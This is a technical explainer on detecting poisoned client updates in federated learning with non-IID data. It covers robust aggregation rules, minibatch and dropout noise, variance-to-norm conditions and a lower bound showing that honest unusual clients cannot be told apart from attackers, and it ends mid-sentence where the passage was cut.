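# Telling poisoned updates from ordinary training noise in federated learning with non-IID data

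## Federated training, poisoning and what the server can see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, such as phones, hospitals or banks, without collecting the data in one place. Each party (a client) trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which combines the results into one shared model. The name comes from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016). The researchers worked at Google and had phone keyboards and photo apps in mind, where the most useful data are also the most private.

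Keeping clients' data private weakens security. The server cannot check what a client trained on, or whether it trained at all, so a client can send a poisoned update, which makes the shared model worse or plants a particular mistake in it. Honest updates also differ from one another, because training involves random draws and clients hold different kinds of data. This makes it harder to detect poisoned updates by looking for ones that differ from the rest.

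### One round of training

At the start of each round, the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model, a long list of numbers called weights. Each client trains its copy by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It splits its data at random into small groups, or minibatches. For each minibatch $b$, it computes the gradient, the direction in which the model's error on those examples rises fastest, and moves the weights a step the other way: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After one or more passes over its data, the client sends back its update, the difference between the weights it ends with and the weights it received. The server averages the updates in proportion to each client's number of examples and adds the average to the model. McMahan and colleagues named this procedure Federated Averaging.

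As a toy example, suppose the model is a single weight $w$, each training example is a number $z$, and the error on each example is $\tfrac12(w-z)^2$. The gradient is then $w - z$, and the mean of the data is the value of $w$ that minimizes the average error. The server sends $w = 10$ to three clients, which train with learning rate $\eta = 0.5$ and minibatches of two examples.

| Client | Data | Minibatches, in the order drawn | Weight after each step | Update |
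|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 14, 16, 18 | (12, 14), then (16, 18) | 10 → 11.5 → 14.25 | +4.25 |
| B | 6, 8, 10, 12 | (6, 8), then (10, 12) | 10 → 8.5 → 9.75 | −0.25 |
| C | 1, 3 | (1, 3) | 10 → 6 | −4 |

The weighted average is (4 × 4.25 − 4 × 0.25 − 2 × 4) / 10 = 0.8, and the new model is 10.8.

The mean of all ten examples is exactly 10, so the server started from the best value, yet three honest clients sent it updates ranging from −4 to +4.25. That spread comes mostly from between-client difference, because A, B and C hold different data. The random order in which each client draws its examples adds within-client noise. If A had drawn (16, 18) before (12, 14), its weight would have gone from 10 to 13.5 to 13.25, and its update would have been +3.25 instead of +4.25, nearly a quarter smaller with the same model and data. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and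 colleagues, 2026), a review of how data affect federated training, also distinguishes gradient noise inside a client from divergence across clients.

Clients take several steps before reporting because communication is slow compared with computation. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, McMahan and colleagues needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when each client computed one full gradient per round, and as few as 18 when clients took many small steps, provided the data were spread evenly. With unevenly spread data the gain was smaller, from 483 rounds to 173. Taking more local steps also makes the defender's job harder. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey of the field, points out that it lets the clients' models drift further apart before the server averages them.

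### Dropout, and two things with similar names

Dropout, like minibatch sampling, adds randomness to a client's training. On each pass, the client switches off a new random set of the network's units (the mask) and computes the gradient for the thinned network. All units stay on after training. Dropout is meant to keep the network from relying too heavily on a few units.

The dropout mask affects the update because the weights feeding a dropped unit receive no gradient on that pass. One of the digit networks that McMahan and colleagues used has two hidden layers of 200 units each. If a client applied dropout to both layers, there would be $2^{400}$ possible masks, more than $10^{120}$, so two runs on identical data would practically never use the same sequence of masks.

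Engineers also speak of clients "dropping out" when a phone loses its connection in the middle of a round, which is unrelated to masks. The server doesn't receive an update from a disconnected client, but it can plan for this. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes one remedy, which is to ask 1.3 times as many clients as the round needs and take the first ones that respond.

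*Expanding the Reach of Federated Learning by Reducing Client Resource Requirements* (2018) introduced "federated dropout" to save bandwidth and computation. The scheme removes a fixed number of units from each fully connected layer, the client trains the smaller model, and the server maps the result back onto the full one. In *Federated Dropout*, Wen, Jeon and Huang (2021) have the server generate a separate sub-model for each device, removing more or fewer units according to the state of that device's wireless channel. The server knows which units each client had, so it can account for the gaps in the update, whereas with ordinary dropout the masks never leave the client.

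### Different clients, different data

Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) across clients when each client's dataset looks like a random sample from everyone's. In practice they almost never are. Clients may hold labels in different proportions, as with pictures of kangaroos, which come mainly from Australia and zoos. They may hold the same labels with different features, as when two people write the same word with different slants and stroke widths. They may hold very different amounts of data. They may also label the same input differently, since people disagree about whether a sentence sounds positive. The examples of label, feature and quantity differences come mostly from *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, which adds that real datasets probably mix all of these differences.

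Disagreement about labels is the hardest of these for a defender to handle, because an honest client with unusual opinions and a malicious client that swapped labels on purpose may train on identical datasets.

Most experiments simulate only unequal labels, by cutting up a standard dataset. McMahan and colleagues sorted 60,000 digit images by label, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave two blocks to each of 100 clients, so that most clients saw only two digits. They called this split pathological. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, replaced it with a dial. For each client they drew a label mix at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of proportions that sum to one:

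$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p),$$

where $p$ is the overall label mix and $\alpha$ sets how closely clients follow it. As $\alpha$ grows without limit all clients share the same mix. As it approaches zero each client holds a single class. With 100 clients holding 500 images each from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy under plain Federated Averaging fell to 30.1% in the most skewed settings, against 86.0% for ordinary training on pooled data.

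Dirichlet splits are still common, but the same $\alpha$ can produce different splits in different papers. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses $\alpha = 0.5$ and writes the distribution as $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha \cdot \mathbf{1}_K)$, which gives each of the $K$ classes the parameter $\alpha$. Hsu and colleagues divide $\alpha$ among the classes. With ten equally common classes, any one label makes up 10% of a client's data on average under both formulas, but at $\alpha = 0.5$ the standard deviation of that share is about 12 percentage points under the 2026 paper's formula and 24 under Hsu and colleagues'. Their formula would need $\alpha = 5$ to match the 2026 paper's split.

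*Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021) describes another variant, which divides each class separately among the clients in Dirichlet proportions. This gives clients different amounts of data as well as different mixes of labels. Of the papers with label-skewed splits that *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (2024) reviewed, 60.3% did not mention unequal amounts, even where their splitting method produced them. In such a test, detector errors that seem to come from unusual labels may come partly from some clients having little data.

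### Poisoning and Byzantine clients

An attacker who controls a client can either change the training examples and let the client train as usual (data poisoning) or change the update itself (model poisoning). Model poisoning is more powerful because the attacker can choose the update's values directly, and a defence that stopped every model-poisoning attack would also stop data poisoning. But data poisoning can be harder to detect because the update comes from genuine SGD and contains real minibatch noise.

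Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack, or backdoor, changes the model's behaviour on a few inputs, for example by making it classify green cars as birds, and leaves its behaviour on other inputs unchanged. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, use "poisoning" only for untargeted attacks and list backdoors separately, while *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* counts both as poisoning. The broader definition is more useful for judging whether an update is corrupt.

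How often a client takes part also varies. With hundreds of millions of phones, any one phone may join a single round or none, so the server has no history to judge it by. When the clients are a handful of institutions, most join every round. The server can then compare a client's update with its previous ones, but a malicious client can attack in every round.

Theorists usually ignore these distinctions and assume the worst case, in which a Byzantine client may send any message, know the whole system including the defence, and collude with others. The fault need not be malicious; *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists stalled processes and "biases in the way the data samples are distributed" among the practical causes of Byzantine failure. On that reading, an honest client with unusual data counts as faulty. This is reasonable enough for a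 datacentre that shuffles its own data, but in federated learning it would treat as faulty many of the clients the system exists to learn from.

Blanchard and colleagues also proved that a single Byzantine client can set any weighted average to any value. In the toy round, suppose C tries to move the shared weight from 10 to 20. A and B together contribute 17 − 1 = 16 to the weighted sum, so C sends +42, which makes the average update (16 + 2 × 42) / 10 = 10.

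### Flagging clients and robust aggregation

The server can respond to poisoning in two broad ways. It can examine each update, give the client a suspicion score and flag clients whose score passes a threshold. Some of these detectors compare updates with one another, and others test them against a small clean dataset that the server keeps. The other response is robust aggregation, which keeps every client but replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of outliers. Wang and colleagues note that defenders usually combine the two.

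Four aggregation rules recur in the literature. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which treat each weight of the model separately. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) uses the geometric median, which treats each update as one point in space. Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum. In the table, $u_1, \dots, u_n$ are the updates, $u_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th coordinate of update $i$, and $f$ is the number of Byzantine clients the server prepares for. The last column applies each rule to five equally weighted clients, with $f = 1$. The four honest clients send +4.25, +1, −0.25 and −1, and the attacker sends +42.

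| Rule | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i$ | 9.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | The middle value in each coordinate: $g_k = \mathrm{med}\{u_{1,k}, \dots, u_{n,k}\}$ | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | The average in each coordinate after removing the largest and smallest fraction $\beta$ of values, which leaves the set $U_k$: $g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)n}\sum_{x \in U_k} x$ (here $\beta = 0.2$) | 1.67 |
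| Geometric median | The point with the smallest weighted sum of distances to all updates: $\arg\min_z \sum_i a_i \lVert z - u_i \rVert$, with weights $a_i$ that sum to 1 | 1 |
| Krum | The single update closest to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours $N_i$: the $u_i$ that minimises $\sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$ | −0.25 |

The honest average is 1, so all four robust rules do far better than the plain one. Krum counts only near neighbours to guard against collusion. If it summed distances to every update, colluding clients could send some extreme values to pull the centre of the whole group away, then place one more update at that centre, and Krum would select it. Practitioners often prefer MultiKrum, which keeps several updates instead of one. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

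If honest client C, at −4, replaces the attacker, the average of the five updates is 0. The trimmed mean is close, at −0.08, but it discards A and C, the two clients whose data differ most from everyone else's. Krum keeps only B's update. Both rules are working as designed. Yin and colleagues assume that all clients draw their data from one distribution, and Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest gradients scatter independently around the same true gradient. Under those assumptions, ignoring the extremes loses little because the updates in the middle carry the same information. With non-IID data, the clients at the extremes may hold the only examples of some class. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers, that non-IID data both weaken robust aggregation and give attackers skewed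 updates to exploit.

When client C sends −4, it may be an honest client that holds the examples 1 and 3. Its owner may also have replaced its real examples with 1 and 3, or the client may have made the number up without training. In a real network, the update has millions of coordinates instead of one, which gives the server more to examine, but it also carries the effect of minibatches and dropout masks that the server never saw. The server therefore has to judge which kind of client sent an unusual update without seeing the data or the random draws that produced it.

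## How far honest updates differ when nobody attacks

Before a server can call an update unusual, it needs to know how widely updates spread when every client is honest. The simplest case is a round in which each client computes one gradient on one minibatch and sends it. Let $F_i(w)$ be client $i$'s average error over all of its examples and all possible dropout masks, and let $F$ be the mean of these errors over the $n$ clients. The gradient that client $i$ sends is then a sum of four parts:

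$$g_i = \underbrace{\nabla F}_{\text{common gradient}} + \underbrace{(\nabla F_i - \nabla F)}_{\text{between-client difference}} + \underbrace{\epsilon_i^{\text{batch}}}_{\text{minibatch noise}} + \underbrace{\epsilon_i^{\text{mask}}}_{\text{dropout noise}}$$

At fixed weights, the between-client difference depends only on the client's data, so it stays the same each time the client recomputes its gradient. Minibatch noise is the gap between the gradient on the examples the client drew and the gradient on its whole dataset, both averaged over all dropout masks. Dropout noise is the gap between the gradient on the drawn examples under the masks the client drew and the gradient on the same examples averaged over all masks.

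Minibatch noise averages to zero for each client, and dropout noise averages to zero for each minibatch. The cross terms in the squared distance between $g_i$ and $\nabla F$ therefore vanish on average, which leaves three variances:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{E}\lVert g_i - \nabla F\rVert^2 = \zeta^2 + \underbrace{\sigma^2_{\text{batch}} + \sigma^2_{\text{mask}}}_{\sigma^2}.$$

Wu, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks*, call $\sigma^2$ the inner variation and $\zeta^2$ the outer variation. They proved that both limit how well the geometric median can recover the true gradient. With $f$ Byzantine clients out of $n$, and $f$ below half,

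$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \text{geometric median} - \nabla F\rVert^2 \le C^2(\sigma^2 + \zeta^2), \qquad C = \frac{2(n-f)}{n-2f}.$$

The factor $C^2$ is about 7 when a fifth of the clients are Byzantine and 36 when two-fifths are. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual error may be much smaller. The bound weights the two variances equally, so variance from differences in honest clients' data raises it as much as the same amount of variance from random noise.

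Noise within a client's updates is worth distinguishing from differences between clients because a client can reduce only the noise by computing more. Theorists often bound the two separately in their proofs, as in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* (2024).

### Larger minibatches shrink the noise only

If a client draws its $b$ examples independently, its minibatch noise has $1/b$ of the variance of a single example's gradient. Dropout noise shrinks in the same way if the client draws a fresh mask for each example and layer, because the minibatch then averages over $b$ independent masks. *STLM Engineering Report* (2024) defines dropout this way.

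The figures in the following table are invented. They assume $\zeta^2 = 1$, a minibatch variance of 32 per example and a dropout variance of 16 per example.

| Batch size $b$ | Between-client $\zeta^2$ | Minibatch, $32/b$ | Dropout, $16/b$ | Total | Share due to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 320 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 87% |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

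Ten times as much computation cuts the total variance by more than half, but the typical distance of an honest gradient from the common one, which is the square root of that variance, falls only from 1.58 to 1.07. Increasing the minibatch size beyond that point gives the server almost no further benefit.

Clients usually draw minibatches without replacement, which lowers minibatch noise further. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD*, derive an extra factor of $(N-b)/(N-1)$ for a dataset of $N$ examples. For a client with 500 images, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Hsu and colleagues, the minibatch variance at $b = 320$ would be 0.036 instead of 0.1. The factor does not apply to dropout variance, which at 0.05 would now be the larger of the two. At $b = 500$ the client uses all its data, so the minibatch noise disappears, but a dropout variance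 of 0.032 remains and the client still produces a different gradient each time.

The server also can't calculate from the variance alone how often an honest gradient falls very far from the mean. The calculation would be easy if the noise were Gaussian, but in earlier tests that the same paper cites, minibatch noise was close to Gaussian only early in training and with minibatches above 256.

### What dropout does to a gradient

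A network with one hidden unit can show how dropout works. Suppose the unit outputs 1, a weight $w = 1$ connects it to the prediction, the target is 3, and the error is half the squared difference between the prediction and the target. Without dropout, the prediction is 1 and the gradient for $w$ is $1 - 3 = -2$.

Now suppose the client drops the unit half the time. Dropout scales up the surviving units, here by a factor of 2, to keep the average output unchanged. When the unit is off, $w$ gets a gradient of 0. When it is on, the prediction is 2 and the gradient is $(2 - 3) \times 2 = -2$. The average gradient over the two cases is $-1$, so the dropout noise is either $+1$ or $-1$, with a variance of 1.

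Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, define dropout noise in this way for any network. For an example $x$ and a mask $m$,

$$\xi(x, m) = \nabla \ell(w; x, m) - \mathbb{E}_{m'}\big[\nabla \ell(w; x, m')\big].$$

If the client averages each example's gradient over $k$ independent dropout masks, the covariance of the dropout noise falls to $1/k$ of its original value. With four masks per example, the dropout variance in the first row of the table would drop from 0.5 to 0.125 and the total from 2.5 to 2.125, but the client would have to process every example four times.

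A server that had clients average away dropout noise to get cleaner updates might also end up with a worse model. Wei and colleagues trained language models on the standard text collections Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 with different values of $k$. Performance on held-out text got worse as $k$ grew, although the expected objective stayed the same. When they added artificial noise to the $k = 4$ gradients to restore the missing covariance, performance recovered. Dropout noise therefore helps training, at least in these models.

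Dropout has a second effect, which no amount of averaging removes. In the one-unit network the mean gradient under dropout is $-1$, whereas the full network's gradient is $-2$. The weight that minimises the expected error moves from 3 to 1.5. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Dropout Algorithm*, give the general formula for networks with one hidden layer and squared error. Let $u_k(x)$ be hidden unit $k$'s contribution to the prediction, let $r$ be the share of units dropped, and let $e_i$ be the full network's prediction error on example $i$. On average, dropout training follows the gradient of

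$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i^2 + \frac{r}{2N(1-r)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_k u_k(x_i)^2.$$

The second sum penalises units that contribute a lot to the prediction. If every client uses the same drop rate, they may share most of this shift, although it also depends on each client's inputs. If one client trains without dropout, the shift becomes a difference between clients. Two honest clients that both hold the example above would then send average gradients of $-2$ and $-1$, and larger minibatches wouldn't bring them closer. The same problem arises if the server computes a reference gradient on its own clean data with dropout off, because the clients are optimising a slightly different objective.

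### The size and direction of dropout noise

Zhang and colleagues also derive the covariance of dropout noise. For the weights of hidden unit $k$ it is

$$\Sigma_{kk} = \frac{r}{1-r}\,A_k A_k^{\top} + \frac{r}{(1-r)^2}\sum_{j\neq k} B_{kj}B_{kj}^{\top},$$

$$A_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big(e_{i\setminus k} + \tfrac{u_k(x_i)}{1-r}\Big)\nabla u_k(x_i), \qquad B_{kj} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_j(x_i)\,\nabla u_k(x_i),$$

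where $e_{i\setminus k}$ is the prediction error on example $i$ without unit $k$. The first term comes from switching unit $k$ itself on and off. The second comes from the other units, whose presence or absence changes the prediction error and so changes the gradient that unit $k$ receives. In the one-unit network only the first term exists, with $r/(1-r) = 1$ and $A = -3 + 2 = -1$, which gives the variance of 1 found above.

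Lowering the drop rate from $r = 0.5$ to $r = 0.1$ divides the first coefficient by 9 and the second by about 16. *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) notes that the original dropout work used 0.5, that later models often use 0.1, and that some recent models trained on very large datasets use no dropout. Dropout noise is therefore likely to matter more with an older network design, or with a small dataset that needs heavy dropout.

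The covariance formula assumes that all $N$ examples share one mask at each step, so adding more examples doesn't shrink the noise as it does with separate masks. In the extreme case where every example reacts to the mask in the same way, dropout in the invented example would contribute a variance of 16 at any batch size, far more than all the other sources combined. Ordinary dropout avoids this by drawing a separate mask for each example. Stochastic depth, a related method that skips whole blocks of layers, may draw once per example or once for the whole minibatch, according to Liu and colleagues. A defender who relies on the $1/b$ rule should check which of these the clients' software does.

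Dropout noise is also uneven across directions. Zhang, Zhou and Xu (2021), in *Dropout in training neural networks*, isolated this noise by training networks on full datasets, which removes minibatch noise, then freezing the weights and computing gradients under thousands of different dropout masks. In networks for digits, photographs and translation, the noise was larger in directions where the error surface was steeper. A detector that uses plain distance assumes equal spread in every direction, so it will misjudge how unusual an update is, because the same distance is common in one direction and rare in another.

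### Does dropout always add noise?

Liu and colleagues report that dropout can make gradients more consistent early in training, which seems to contradict the preceding paragraphs. They trained two small image models on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled photographs, one without dropout and one with a drop rate of 0.1. At various points in training, they computed gradients on random minibatches and measured how much each pair differed in direction as (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. For roughly the first 1,000 steps, the directions varied less in the model with dropout.

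They also compared each minibatch gradient with the gradient on the whole dataset with dropout off. Dropout lowered the average error in direction over the first 1,500 steps for every model and optimiser they tried. Ordinary dropout reduced it by 6.7% to 17.4%, and stochastic depth gave the largest reduction, 18.7%. After about 1,000 steps, however, the dropout model's gradients pointed further from the whole-dataset gradient than those of the model without dropout.

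The result is compatible with the variance decomposition. At fixed weights, dropout noise always adds to the variance around the mask-averaged gradient, because a variance can't be negative. But averaging over masks also changes each example's gradient, and these averaged gradients may differ less across examples. The total variance falls if minibatch noise decreases by more than dropout adds.

It is unclear how much of the measured effect arises this way. Liu and colleagues compared two separately trained models, and part of the difference may come from the models' different weights. Their measures also ignore gradient length, so a fall in the variance of directions needn't mean a fall in $\sigma^2$. Still, a server has no good reason to assume that clients with dropout always send more scattered gradients than clients without it, and in the first rounds the directions of their gradients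 may be less scattered.

### Longer local training brings out the data

If client $i$ takes $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ before it reports, its update is $-\eta$ times the sum of $K$ gradients. Suppose for the moment that the expected gradients barely change over those steps. The between-client difference then points the same way every time, so its sum grows as $K$ and its square as $K^2$. Noise that is independent from step to step partly cancels, and its variance grows only as $K$. The mean squared distance between an honest update and the common one is

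$$\eta^2\,(K^2\zeta^2 + K\sigma^2).$$

With the invented figures at $b = 32$, where $\zeta^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1.5$, and leaving out the factor $\eta^2$:

| Local steps $K$ | Data differences, $K^2\zeta^2$ | Noise, $K\sigma^2$ | Total | Share due to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 10 | 100 | 15 | 115 | 87% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 150 | 10,150 | 98.5% |

Ten steps on minibatches of 32 give the same 87% as one step on a minibatch of 320, because the client processes 320 examples in both cases and, under these assumptions, only that total affects how noise compares with data differences. After long local training, an honest update mostly reflects the client's data. If the client ran the same training again, it would produce a similar update, while two clients with different data would still produce very different ones.

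Real training departs from these assumptions in two ways. First, a client's drift slows because its gradient shrinks as it approaches the weights that suit its own data. In the toy round of the previous section, client A's data have a mean of 15, so A's weight would move from 10 towards 15 and then stop. With full gradients and $\eta = 0.5$, it would move by 2.5 in one step and by 3.75 in two, well short of double. The $K^2$ rule best describes the first steps, or training with a small learning rate.

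The other departure is that minibatches within one pass over the data are not independent. Each pass uses every example once, so the minibatch noise would cancel by the end of the pass if the weights stayed fixed. At a fixed weight of 10, for example, client A's two minibatches would contribute steps of 1.5 and 3.5, which add up to 5 in either order. Its actual updates for the two orders were 4.25 and 3.25 only because the first step changed the weight at which A computed the second. Dropout uses new masks for every minibatch, so its noise doesn't cancel in this way. After whole passes with a small learning rate, dropout may therefore account for a larger share of the within-client noise than it does in a single minibatch gradient.

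### The variance-to-norm ratio

Whether a given amount of honest spread is a problem depends on how large the true gradient is. If all clients point roughly north and differ by a few degrees, a robust rule can find north easily. If they point everywhere, the average may still be north, but the attacker's direction looks no stranger than anyone else's. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, measure this by the variance-to-norm ratio and state the condition under which a rule has a guarantee:

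$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert g - \mathbb{E}g\rVert^2}}{\lVert \mathbb{E}g\rVert} \le k(n, f).$$

Here $g$ is an honest gradient whose mean is the true gradient, and the limit $k(n,f)$ depends on the aggregation rule, the number of clients $n$ and the number of Byzantine clients $f$. When the condition holds, the rule's expected output makes an acute angle with the true gradient whatever the Byzantine clients send. Because of this angle, a small step reduces the error on average. The output's higher moments must also meet further requirements.

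El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019) explain in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* that rules relying only on statistics need some limit on how far honest updates differ, because these rules work like a vote. If the honest majority doesn't agree on a direction, a coordinated minority can decide the result.

The limits differ widely between rules. Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) selects the $n-f$ updates whose largest pairwise distance is smallest, then averages them. Its ratio must stay below $(n-f)/(2f)$, which is 1.3 for 18 clients, 5 of them Byzantine. For the same numbers, El Mhamdi and colleagues put MultiKrum's limit at 0.08, about one-sixteenth of MDA's.

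They then measured the ratio itself over the first 100 steps of training an image classifier, with minibatches of up to 256 examples. MultiKrum's condition failed at every batch size, and MDA's failed with $f = 5$ even at 256. With $f = 1$, MDA's condition could hold, but the paper is inconsistent about the batch size needed, giving 128 as safe in the text and 32 in the plot's caption.

MDA failed at a minibatch size of 256, so the ratio of noise to gradient length must have exceeded MDA's limit, which with $f = 5$ is 1.3 for 18 clients and 1.5 for the 20 in the main experiments. An honest gradient therefore typically differed from the true gradient by more than that gradient's length, even though the clients' data did not differ. Noise variance falls as $1/b$, so the ratio falls only as $1/\sqrt{b}$. Reducing it from 1.3 to MultiKrum's limit of 0.08 would take a minibatch about 260 times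 larger, which is more than the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as Guerraoui and colleagues point out, so a rule may work well even when the condition fails. But El Mhamdi and colleagues found that, with 8 of 20 clients Byzantine, an attack that made small changes in every coordinate reduced the accuracy of a system using MDA from 67% to around 40%. They attribute the drop to the unmet condition. Larger minibatches made the system more robust. Some later theory avoids the condition. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proposes a robustness criterion that a rule can satisfy whatever the distribution of honest gradients. The spread of those gradients then affects how large the error may be, but not whether the guarantee applies.

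### Why the ratio gets worse

As training approaches a good model, the true gradient shrinks towards zero. The spread of honest updates usually doesn't shrink as fast, because the gradients of individual examples still differ even when they average to zero. The spread would also vanish if the model fitted every example perfectly, but with non-IID data that may never happen, particularly where clients label the same input differently.

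Putting the total honest spread, $\sqrt{\zeta^2 + \sigma^2}$, in the numerator extends the ratio to non-IID data. The published limits assume identically distributed gradients, so they are only a rough guide for this version. With the invented figures at $b = 32$, the spread is 1.58. If the true gradient has length 2, the ratio is 0.79, below MDA's limit of 1.3. When the true gradient shrinks to 0.5, the ratio rises to 3.2. Even an unlimited batch size would only lower it to 2, because $\zeta^2$ remains. In the previous section's toy round, the common gradient was zero, so the ratio was infinite even without an attacker.

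Honest clients may also add noise on purpose. Under differential privacy, a client adds random Gaussian noise to its gradient so that nobody can tell whether a particular example was in its data. Guerraoui and colleagues give the standard deviation in each coordinate as

$$s = \frac{2G\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{b\,\varepsilon},$$

where $G$ is the largest permitted gradient length and smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. The noise enters every coordinate, so its total length grows with the square root of the number of weights. The digit network in the experiments of El Mhamdi and colleagues has 79,510 weights. At $b = 256$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the noise would be about 21 times as long as the largest gradient a client may send. That is too much for MDA even with a single Byzantine client among 20, where the limit is 9.5. Guerraoui and colleagues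 conclude that the two protections are incompatible for large models when combined directly.

### Missing measurements

These experiments don't show how large the three variances are in a real federated system. El Mhamdi and colleagues measured one total ratio for clients with IID data, which leaves out differences between clients, and they stopped after 100 steps, when the true gradient is usually still large. Their clients also sent single gradients instead of the results of local training. Zhang, Zhou and Xu isolated dropout noise, but in centralised training without minibatches, and Liu and colleagues measured directions, also in centralised training. None of these experiments separates dropout noise from minibatch noise across federated clients, so no measurement supports the two-to-one split in the invented example.

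A simulation could supply the missing figures. The experimenter would freeze the shared model partway through training and have each client compute many gradients on one minibatch with different dropout masks to measure the dropout variance. Repeating this on new minibatches and averaging over enough masks for each one would give the minibatch variance. The differences between the clients' long-run average gradients would give $\zeta^2$. Running the experiment at several points in training, with one local step and then with many, would show when each source dominates. A deployed server can't separate these sources in ordinary rounds, because each client sends one update per round that already combines them.

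## What theory says no server can distinguish

Suppose every client could repeat its computation until the noise from minibatches and dropout masks had averaged out. The server would then know each client's expected gradient exactly. It still could not tell an honest client with unusual data from a malicious client that pretends to have such data. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this observation into a lower bound. Let a fraction $\delta$ of the clients be Byzantine, let $F$ be the average error of the honest clients, and let their expected gradients differ by at most $\zeta^2$ in mean square. For any training algorithm, there are problems on which the final model $\hat w$ satisfies

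$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \nabla F(\hat w)\rVert^2 \ge \frac{\delta\zeta^2}{4}.$$

At the best model this gradient would be zero. Computing more gradients or training for longer does not lower the bound.

### Two worlds with identical messages

The proof compares two situations in which the server receives the same messages but the right answers differ. In a simple example, ten clients train a single weight $w$. Nine have the error $\tfrac12 w^2$, which is smallest at $w = 0$, so they send the gradient $w$. The tenth sends $w - 10$, as would a client whose best weight is 10.

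In world one, all ten clients are honest. Their mean gradient is $w - 1$, so the right answer is $w = 1$. The tenth client's gradient differs from the mean by 9 and each of the others by 1, which gives $\zeta^2 = 0.1 \times 81 + 0.9 \times 1 = 9$.

In world two, the tenth client is lying. Only the other nine count, and the right answer is $w = 0$.

Whatever weight the server tries, it gets the same ten replies in both worlds, so it must produce the same output in both. The two right answers are 1 apart, so any output is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the worlds.

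| Server's output | Error in world one | Error in world two |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Median, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Halfway, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In this example the length of the true gradient equals the error in $w$, so the squared gradient is at least 0.25 in the worse world. If the odd client's optimum is at $a$ instead of 10, the right answers are $\delta a$ and 0, $\zeta^2$ is $\delta(1-\delta)a^2$, and the squared gradient is at least $\delta^2a^2/4$, or $\delta\zeta^2/(4(1-\delta))$. This is slightly more than the theorem's figure of 0.225 here. Choosing at random doesn't help. For example, a server that tosses a coin between 0 and 1 has an average squared error of 0.5 in both worlds.

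A detector faces the same problem. If it flags the tenth client, it catches the only attacker in world two but discards the only holder of unusual data in world one. A longer history of updates would not help, because the histories are identical in both worlds.

The server can do better only with information from outside the messages. Karimireddy and colleagues cite earlier methods that handle non-IID data when the server holds the entire training set, but a server with all the data has little need for federated learning. Knowing how common attackers are would also help. If the server had good reason to believe that the tenth client was honest with probability 0.95, it could output 0.95, and its average squared error would be 0.0475, about a fifth of the worst-case figure.

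A known bound on $\zeta^2$ also limits how far a malicious client can lie without being detected. Suppose the server knows that $\zeta^2$ among honest clients never exceeds 9. If the tenth client claimed an optimum of 1,000, $\zeta^2$ would have to be 90,000 in world one, so the server could rule out that world and ignore the client. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that suitable robust rules reduce the squared gradient to the order of $\delta\zeta^2$, so their lower bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

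### Averaging removes noise but not differences between clients

The within-client variance $\sigma^2$ does not appear in the bound. If the model barely moves over $T$ rounds, averaging a client's gradients over those rounds cuts the noise variance to $\sigma^2/T$, as a larger minibatch would, but leaves $\zeta^2$ unchanged.

The guarantee that Karimireddy and colleagues proved for robust training has the same structure. The squared gradient, averaged over $T$ rounds, is at most of the order

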